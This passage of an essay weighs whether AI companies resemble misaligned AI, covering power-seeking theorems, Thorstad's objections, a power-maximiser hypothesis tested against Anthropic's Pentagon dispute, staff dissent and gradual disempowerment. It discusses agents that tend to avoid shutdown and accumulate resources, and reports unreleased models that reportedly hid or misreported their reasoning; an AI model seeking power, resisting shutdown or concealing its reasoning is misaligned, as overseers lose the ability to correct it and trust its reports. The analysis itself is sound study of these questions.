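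Turner and colleagues' theorem covers far more complicated cases. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, and the futures available in the larger region include a relabelled copy of all those in the smaller one. Then, at any discount rate, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger region as favour the smaller. Researchers usually model shutdown as a single state with no exit, so most rearrangements favour staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

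### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorem is about keeping options open, which is far less extreme than taking control of humanity. Killing or subduing people might even reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer others to deal with.

He also objects to counting goals without asking who chooses them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, rob her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to attack her. Likewise, designers choose an AI's rewards, so anyone who expects them to choose badly needs a separate argument.

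His cleverest example is "Dreamland", a large, sealed network of harmless states that designers substitute for the off state, where the agent does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten states and the room still had two, the highest reward would fall in Dreamland in ten of every twelve assignments. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to go there and never leave, which would give designers an easy way to make them harmless. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is hardly different from being switched off, but in that case the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will do.

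Thorstad adds that such models describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to consider the reasons against doing so. His objections show that the case for expecting advanced AI to seek power depends mostly on further arguments about how people build AI and what it learns, rather than on the theorems. They don't show that advanced AI will be safe.

A 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares may be more relevant to companies. Their agent moves resources between regions of the universe and cares about each region to some degree. It will take a region's resources if they would gain it more elsewhere than the most it could lose by spoiling the region. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to his grinding coffee beans, which he cares little about, every morning. He points out that designers could make the agent care more. Courts and regulators partly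 serve this purpose for companies by penalizing harm to outsiders. A company that expects such harm to cost it at most $1 billion still has a reason to accept it for a gain of $2 billion, even if it has no interest in power for its own sake.

### Conditions a company would have to meet

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to a company only if the company acts as a single agent with one stable objective and chooses the best policy for it. OpenAI did not fit this description in November 2023, when four directors pursued a different policy from more than 700 employees.

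People choose companies' objectives, and not at random. Founders write missions, investors pay for growth, and customers pay for products they like. This undermines the mathematical argument, which also depends on the count of possible rewards being a guide to a company's actual objective. It may strengthen the argument's conclusion, though, because investors prefer companies that want to grow. If AI companies do seek power, selection by investors is a better explanation than the number of goals that would favour it.

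Growth would also have to leave a company with at least as wide a range of possible futures as it had before, and it isn't obvious that growth does this. Anthropic has many more choices than it had as a start-up, but because it has signed commitments of nearly $900 billion, it can no longer become a small research institute.

Companies don't meet these conditions well enough for the theorem to support strong conclusions about them. The informal argument still applies, because a company that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to dominate the economy both need chips. A company's chip purchases are therefore very weak evidence of which goal it has.

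The essayist Nicholas Carr draws a bolder conclusion from all this buying. In Bostrom's best-known story, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including humanity, into paperclips. Carr's essay, excerpted in *Is AI the Paperclip?* (Nielsen, 2026), suggests reading the story as a fable about the people who make AI. In his view, AI is the paperclip, because its makers are harvesting the world's resources in a single-minded attempt to improve it. Chiang interpreted Musk's strawberry fields example similarly in 2017.

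Carr casts "we" as the maximiser, so his reading concerns society or the industry more than any one company. It describes the scale of the spending well, but the AI in Bostrom's story would keep making paperclips long after anyone had a use for them. Investors in data centres expect a return, and most would presumably stop investing if they no longer expected one.

### Shallow habits over a hungry core

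In 2026 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, hypothesised that the leading AI companies maximise power and that their safety work is a set of shallow habits. On this view, a company funds safety research, hires people who care about it and writes careful policies as long as these take up little of its total resources. When any of them seriously conflicts with the company's power or its ability to build stronger models, the company weakens or drops it.

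Ruthenis allows that even the company's leaders may sincerely believe in its mission. They come to explain their work in ways that justify whatever the company does, and people who can't do this leave or lose their jobs. Ruthenis claims only that treating the company as a power-maximiser predicts its behaviour well, not that the "entity" is a particular person or department.

Ruthenis cites as evidence the computing power that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got, the departures of safety staff and the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. One person who replied could not recall any AI company keeping a promise to do something safe and expensive later. The nearest exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind because Google had promised an ethics board, but Google let that promise lapse.

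Another reply was that Ruthenis's claim would be just as true of good works at any powerful organisation. Ruthenis could still be right, but the reply suggests that AI companies may need the same remedies as oil or tobacco companies, which governments regulate without settling what the companies really want.

A subtler reply was that most of the hypothesis is right, but power is not a single quantity. A company with more chips than its rival but fewer good researchers is neither more nor less powerful overall. When two ways of gaining power can't be ranked, a company has to choose between them on some other basis, which may be its idea of itself. A company could therefore seek power and still have values that affect many of its decisions.

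The most practical reply came from someone who appeared to work at an AI company. This person said that the people who build stronger models guard their time much more closely than their computing power. They hate safety reviews that delay a launch, but mind much less if safety researchers take 5% of the company's chips, and less still if a separate team does good work without getting in their way. This fits Gan's model, in which a company can lose the prize because of a month's delay. Five per cent of a leading company's chips is a huge amount of computing power by the standards of academic research.

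Research on how to control AI can be valuable even if the company would never have delayed a model for it. One critic therefore goes too far in saying that safety work that never delays anything only protects the company's reputation. But the critic is right that such research can't replace the ability to stop a dangerous release, which necessarily causes delay.

The same defender argued that breaking the Superalignment promise had hurt OpenAI more than making it had helped, because a company good at pursuing its own interests would have promised less or kept its word. On that view, the episode is better evidence of the turmoil after Altman's dismissal than of a hidden maximiser.

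### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Ruthenis asked for any case in the previous four years in which a company had made a meaningful sacrifice for safety that didn't also improve its products or reputation. Ruthenis could think of only one candidate, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was then unresolved. Ruthenis expected one of four outcomes: Anthropic would give in, the government would compel it by law, the Pentagon would wear down Anthropic's limits over time, or the government would destroy the company. Ruthenis promised to think better of Anthropic if it kept both the partnership and its limits, or if the partnership's end badly hurt the company but it survived as a frontier AI developer.

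Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that records the Intercept obtained by suing show close ties between the military and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

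Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the dispute on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

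President Trump and Hegseth then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. Judge Rita Lin lists these measures in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's record justifying them "slim". The contractor ban may have been the most dangerous of the three for Anthropic, because Amazon and Google supply it with computing power and also work for the military.

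Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. By early April, a California judge had blocked the wider government ban, but an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In August, Judge Lin ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

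The Washington court disagreed on 25 September. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that two of the three judges found the label reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. They took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was already preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

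On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

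### Scoring the prediction

Most of Ruthenis's test has been met. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the partnership. It also survived, went public in November and was still building frontier models that month.

The size of the cost is harder to judge. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it was suing over the label, which gave it a reason to choose a high figure. The contract was worth only about 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. When the appeals judges refused to suspend the label in April, they described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", in a passage quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

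The risk Anthropic took by refusing in February is better evidence of its motives than the harm it eventually suffered. It could not know that a judge would block the widest measures, and Ruthenis's own list of likely outcomes included destruction by the government. A company that cared only about power would have had to think refusing was worth that risk.

One person in the discussion suggested that Anthropic refused in order to assert its power over the government, because giving in would have let officials decide how its future models behave. Refusing may also have helped the company keep staff and win customers who admired the stand. Its objection to autonomous weapons was partly practical, since it said AI was not yet reliable enough for them. These motives are plausible, and the public record can't rule them out.

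Even so, the result counts against the hypothesis as Ruthenis stated it, because Ruthenis had named this outcome in advance and thought it unlikely. It lowers the probability that Anthropic drops its principles whenever keeping them would hurt the company. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI, Google or Meta. The case also concerned limits on how a customer uses a model, so it is weaker evidence that Anthropic would delay a model that a rival was about to match.

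### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies spend money on politics, as we would expect of companies seeking power, but they have taken different positions on regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill requiring safety frameworks, which became law.

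Someone in the discussion of Ruthenis's claim said that supporting laws that bind companies to their own voluntary promises would count against the claim. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 comes close to this, but it required fairly little of Anthropic, which already published a framework.

The campaign money is similarly divided. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman donated personally, so his donation is better evidence about him than about OpenAI's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

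Whether a company spends money to support or oppose regulation doesn't tell us much about whether it seeks power, because a company that wanted power might fight regulation to move faster or support it to burden newcomers. How much money the company gives up would be more informative, but Anthropic's $20 million is only about 1/4,000 of what it raised by going public.

Anthropic may lose more money from its political position than it has spent on donations. In its prospectus, it warns investors of "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It also warns that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*). The Pentagon's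 response had already shown that this risk was realistic, though prospectuses also list unlikely ones.

### Maximising power or keeping up

A simpler hypothesis is that AI companies need enormous resources to compete and believe they can do more good by competing than by dropping out. It explains most of the same facts, since such a company would also buy chips, court investors, lobby governments and abandon promises it couldn't keep without falling behind its rivals. The two hypotheses differ mainly in what a company would do once competition eased.

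| Situation | A company that needs resources to compete | A company that maximises power |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that outsiders can verify slows every company equally | Accepts it | Accepts it only if the rule protects or increases its power |
| The company has a long, secure lead | Spends some of the lead on safety | Extends the lead |
| Every company must let an outside body block releases | Accepts it | Resists, or keeps a way to overrule the body |
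| It has more money than the race requires | Has little use for the rest | Buys influence, including in fields unrelated to AI |

No company has clearly faced any of these situations yet. Anthropic's promise to delay development if it has a clear lead would provide a good test, but a company can always say that its rivals are close. A company might also extend its lead out of an ordinary desire for profit, so doing so wouldn't by itself show that it wanted power.

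Anthropic's founders pledged to give away most of their shares but kept a majority of the votes on most matters. People who mainly wanted to be rich would not make that pledge, but they could have kept the votes either because they wanted power or because they feared that ordinary shareholders would abandon the mission. How they vote when the mission conflicts with their own control will be better evidence of their motives.

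Defenders of Ruthenis's hypothesis can fit it to almost any outcome if they are free to interpret the result afterwards. They can dismiss any safety measure a company keeps as a minor sacrifice, and call any stand that requires a major sacrifice a bid for power. One of the four expected outcomes already has this problem. If Anthropic had refused and the government had destroyed it, Ruthenis would have counted that as support for the claim that only power-seekers survive at the frontier, but it would also have been excellent evidence that Anthropic was not a power-seeker.

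The remedy is to define the terms beforehand, as Ruthenis partly did. For example, a delay might count as costly if it lasted at least three months, no public incident had forced it, and a close rival kept releasing comparable models throughout. The six-week delay Anthropic announced in November is too short to qualify, though a long extension in January could provide a better test.

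## Where the comparison with misaligned AI breaks down

Like Ruthenis's hypothesis, the wider comparison between companies and misaligned AI can fit almost any outcome. Its critics argue that companies differ in important ways from the AI systems that safety researchers fear. *Corporations vs. superintelligences* gives one of the fullest lists of these differences. It appeared on Arbital, a former website that explained ideas in AI safety and mathematics.

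### What companies do better than people

Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. According to Arbital, this is because companies are superhuman at tasks that many people can work on at once, but not much better than their best employee at tasks that can't be divided. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at the board game Go in 2010, it would have had to enter its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

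According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and an employee can often see a better plan than the one the company is following. AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, built a toy model of a company that collects ideas from its staff and uses the best one. The quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of a hundred ideas averages about 125 and the best of a thousand about 132, so nine hundred more ideas add only about seven points. Miles thinks even this overestimates the company, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. When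 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one commentator thought its most famous move was a mistake, and a committee of human players would probably have rejected it.

Companies also react slowly, however many people they employ. Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control them.

These limits matter less when a company can learn by trial and error. In an online debate about the comparison, one participant imagined a gym chain whose phone menu makes it very hard to cancel a membership. Managers reward staff for shorter calls and fewer cancellations, staff keep testing small changes to the menu, and the confusing versions survive, although nobody set out to design them. Another participant objected that an unscrupulous manager could have ordered a confusing menu. The first replied that a start-up where they had worked used to deliberately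 copy other companies' tricks, most of which drove customers away without earning much. If that experience is typical, companies optimise most strongly where they can run many quick tests, as OpenAI did when it chose a flattering version of GPT-4o, and much less strongly when they make decisions they can't rehearse, such as how to respond to a rival's breakthrough.

Miles assumed for simplicity that companies don't use AI, and Arbital pointed out that a company can't improve the basic workings of its employees' minds. AI companies are now an exception on both counts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The objection that companies can only think as well as their best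 people is therefore out of date for AI companies. But people still make these companies' main decisions, so the limits on strategy and speed remain.

### Three directors and no single goal

Several theorems about rational choice show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. Arbital points out that companies don't meet the conditions of these theorems.

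Three directors must choose between releasing a model now, releasing a limited version and waiting. The first ranks the options in that order. The second ranks the limited version first, waiting second and releasing now last. The third ranks waiting first, releasing now second and the limited version last. Two of the three prefer releasing now to the limited version, two prefer the limited version to waiting, and two prefer waiting to releasing now. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's decision depends on the order in which the chair calls the votes.

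Managers also have interests of their own. In Arbital's most extreme example, a company might gain from assassinating a rival's chief executive, but the employees who arranged it would risk prison while other people got most of the benefit. Laziness or fear of personal liability can also keep an executive from doing what would be most profitable for the company.

A company whose factions disagree can still have a misaligned objective, because its choices may serve revenue growth whichever faction wins. Internal disagreement is therefore a weak objection to applying Goodhart's law or selection to companies, but a stronger one to comparisons that require one mind to keep to a plan for years. For a whole company to be deceptively aligned, many employees would have to share an objective and keep it secret, even after leaving. A few executives could do this more easily, but they would be deceiving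 their own staff as well as the public.

### The supposed duty to maximise profit

American law generally doesn't require companies to maximise profit, though people sometimes cite such a duty as evidence that companies have a single goal. In the 1960s, Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install floodlights for night games. A shareholder sued, complaining that the team was losing money and that Wrigley cared more about the neighbourhood and the tradition of daytime baseball than about profit. An Illinois appeals court rejected the suit in 1968 because the shareholder had not shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The US Supreme Court wrote in 2014 that corporate law doesn't require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else.

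Directors can't disregard shareholders altogether. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's founders had used to protect the site's community-minded culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. Directors also have a much stricter duty to get a good price when they are selling control of a company. But directors who blame the law for releasing a model early are usually wrong, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose legal form requires them to consider the public. Most of the pressure comes from investors, pay schemes and rivals.

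Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology and AI, argues that a company can raise its share price while making its shareholders worse off. Many of them also own shares in its competitors. Suppose a fund owns 5% of each of two rivals, and one raises its own value by $10 billion in a way that lowers the other's by $30 billion. The fund gains $500 million on the first and loses $1.5 billion on the second, for a net loss of $1 billion. Amazon is in a somewhat similar position because it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Shareholders are also members of the public, so a company that pollutes their air or risks a catastrophe may harm them more than its dividends help.

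Drexler's argument partly supports the comparison with misaligned AI. If the share price is a poor proxy even for shareholders' interests, it is probably a worse proxy for everyone else's.

### Staff who can refuse

Employees, unlike a model's parameters, can refuse an order, talk to journalists, organise or resign. In 2026, staff at AI companies did several of these things. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes that summer's pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic as partly a response to the concerns in the employees' July letter, though the companies' own security incidents were a more immediate cause.

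In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years spent making models more capable, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to build advanced AI before their competitors did. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes his warning more credible than one from an employee who stood to gain from Anthropic's reputation for powerful technology. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies.

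Two senior colleagues publicly supported Coxon while still employed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger repeated his estimate of the risk of extinction and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026)).

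The following month, *New York* magazine published interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind over several years. They left for different reasons, including military work and a belief that they could study unemployment better elsewhere. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) reports that most had known about the dangers when they joined but later lost trust in the leaders. Staff complained that leaders listened carefully and promised to change but did nothing. Some former employees later worked on independent audits of AI companies.

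By November, the argument inside the companies had become more serious. More than two dozen people familiar with it told Mills that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some of these models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed, whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

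### What the dissent changed

Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Amodei called for a slower pace that same month, but it is hard to say how much Coxon influenced him, because the summer's incidents had already given him good reasons to do so.

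The dissent had less visible effect on what the companies built. OpenAI began training a model much stronger than Astra on 28 August, soon after its first pause. By November, according to company spokespeople, OpenAI had introduced new safety requirements that might slow releases, and Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve its own security. Neither company attributed these changes to pressure from staff.

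Mills's sources were mostly anonymous, and people who talk to journalists are probably more worried than their colleagues. Even so, outsiders would know much less about the unreleased models without these sources. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and if companies keep their best models to themselves, the public will depend even more on employees willing to talk.

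Resigning in protest leaves fewer objectors inside the company. If half of a company's 1,000 researchers are worried, and 100 of them leave and are replaced by people who aren't worried, the worried share falls to 40%. Public statements by employees who stay, such as Hubinger's and Marks's, don't reduce that share. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI also showed that employees don't always use their power to restrain a company.

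### Courts, regulators and bankruptcy

A company has to deal with governments, customers and rivals that are at least about as powerful as it is, while the AI in Arbital's comparison might be able to overpower all of them. Governments have also closed very large firms. In 2002, an American jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after the accounting firm destroyed documents about its client Enron. The firm gave up its licences to audit public companies and soon collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but this did not save the firm.

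A government strong enough to correct an AI company won't necessarily make it safer. The Andersen case shows that a state can shut down a company against its will, and can do so by mistake. Among milder interventions, two attorneys general got OpenAI to accept stricter safety conditions, but the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on the use of its models.

Bankruptcy is an even less selective check. It removes companies that can't pay their debts, and a reckless company with growing sales may have no trouble paying them. When a company does go bankrupt, its creditors will usually want to sell its models and chips, and the highest bidder could be a less careful rival.

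These checks are still a good reason to reject the idea that an AI company is already as hard to stop as a rogue superintelligence. But they work best against one company at a time, and if its competitors continue at the same speed, much of the danger from the race remains.

### An argument that fits almost anyone

The Google DeepMind employee who objected to Casper's post rewrote its first argument with "AI safety researchers" in place of the companies. In this version, researchers also have to earn money, feed themselves and attract partners, and their values and backgrounds don't represent humanity very well either. Optimising for their goals is not the same as optimising for human welfare, so Goodhart's law should apply to them too. The employee had much the same objection to most of the post's other arguments, and concluded that these arguments would count almost as strongly against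 safety researchers as against the companies.

Casper agreed that the points apply to individuals, but replied that individual researchers don't have intelligence, money or power comparable to a company's. The harm from Goodhart's law is greatest under strong optimisation pressure, so a slightly misaligned company is much more dangerous than a slightly misaligned person. Another participant added that a few individuals, such as Altman, are powerful enough to deserve the same concern.

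The reply is a good reason to watch companies more closely than researchers. It is strongest for decisions where the company searches hard for a better score, as in product testing, and weaker for the strategic decisions that companies are bad at optimising.

The other half of the objection is that raising money, lobbying and keeping secrets are weak evidence of a bad objective, because companies with good objectives do them too. Suppose 95% of companies with good objectives do all three, and 99% of those with bad objectives do. Seeing a company do all three then multiplies the odds that its objective is bad by only about 1.04. The company's power affects how much a bad objective would matter, but it doesn't make these activities better evidence of one.

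Casper's reply also applies to governments, which have more power than any AI company and whose goals also differ from the public's. Anyone who accepts his reply should be nearly as careful about the institutions that would restrain the companies as about the companies themselves.

### When AI systems replace the staff

Many of the differences so far exist because people do a company's work, so these differences may not last. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI suddenly seizing power. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them by being needed, since a state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content.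 As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence could weaken, and losses in one area could speed up losses in another.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff could have halted most of the company's work by carrying out their threat to leave. If AI systems did 95% of the work, the same walkout would halt less than 5% of it, unless the people who left did essential work that the AI systems couldn't take over.

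This change could be gradual or abrupt. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), companies that employ both people and machines can gradually reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. But if each company already uses only people or only machines, a small improvement in AI can eliminate all the human-only companies at once. AI companies are closer to the mixed case, so their staff would probably have some warning, but they would need to use their influence while they still had it.

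Making the models obedient would not restore the check that employees provide when they can resign or leak. If an AI workforce carried out an executive's every instruction, the company would act much more like a single agent, which Arbital says companies are not, and its goals would be the executive's. Models that could refuse seriously harmful orders would restore part of that check, but their developers would have to decide which orders count as harmful.

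### The critics of gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could become concentrated in this way but doubts that everyone would lose it. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. The few people who run the leading companies and governments could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to cooperate if they were. On this view, the most convincing versions of the story are about misaligned AI or a small human elite, and most people would have good reason to fear either.

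Kulveit replied that the people formally in charge of an institution often have little say in what it does. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he no longer sets them or decides how to spend them. An AI that served an institution's interests might likewise leave its nominal leaders with nothing to do but approve decisions. A critic answered that Parliament's supporters beheaded one British king and drove out another, so the monarchy didn't lose its power quietly. The history therefore offers only limited support for the idea that people could lose control peacefully and without noticing.

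Another participant doubted that ordinary people would share in the new wealth, because most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That argument is weaker now that investors can buy shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. But Anthropic's public shareholders have little power over the company, so a share in its profits is a poor substitute for the influence its staff have.

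Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) questions whether humans were ever in control, and predicts that cheap copies of models will keep AI fairly decentralised. It also notes that an individual has almost no bargaining power when society unites against them, with or without AI. The same is true of a single employee. But OpenAI's staff had a great deal of power in 2023 because they acted together, and automation threatens this collective power.

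In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, resist new technology or elect politicians who restrict it, and the expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. Events in 2026 give this some support. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of liability for AI agents, similarly relies on people keeping the power to vote and regulate.

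Political resistance will probably last longer than staff resistance, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. But regulators rely on insiders to tell them what is happening, and a company run mostly by AI would have few. A law that gives outside inspectors access to models and records would be easier to pass before companies reach that point.

### What the comparison is good for

Miles noticed that people who accept the comparison draw opposite conclusions from it. Some conclude that governments should control companies much more tightly. Others think that if companies are misaligned superintelligences and have mostly made people richer, advanced AI is nothing to fear. Still others hope to learn how to control AI by studying how societies control companies. The comparison seems to support all three views, so it can't show which is right.

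The comparison is useful for suggesting what to investigate. An investigator can draw on Goodhart's law to ask which numbers a company uses to decide whether to release a product, and on corrigibility to ask who could reverse the decision. Deceptive alignment is a reason to check what the company knew when it made a promise. To test for power-seeking, the investigator can ask what the company would give up if its rivals slowed down. The same questions apply to a hospital or an oil company, and the answers would have to come from records, interviews and the company's behaviour when doing the right thing was expensive.

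Casper suggested that if an AI agent had these companies' record, its makers would shut it down. That may be sensible for an agent whose reasoning nobody can inspect and whose parts can't object. But a company's employees can testify and a court can question its directors, so investigators can find out what went wrong before anyone decides whether to close it.
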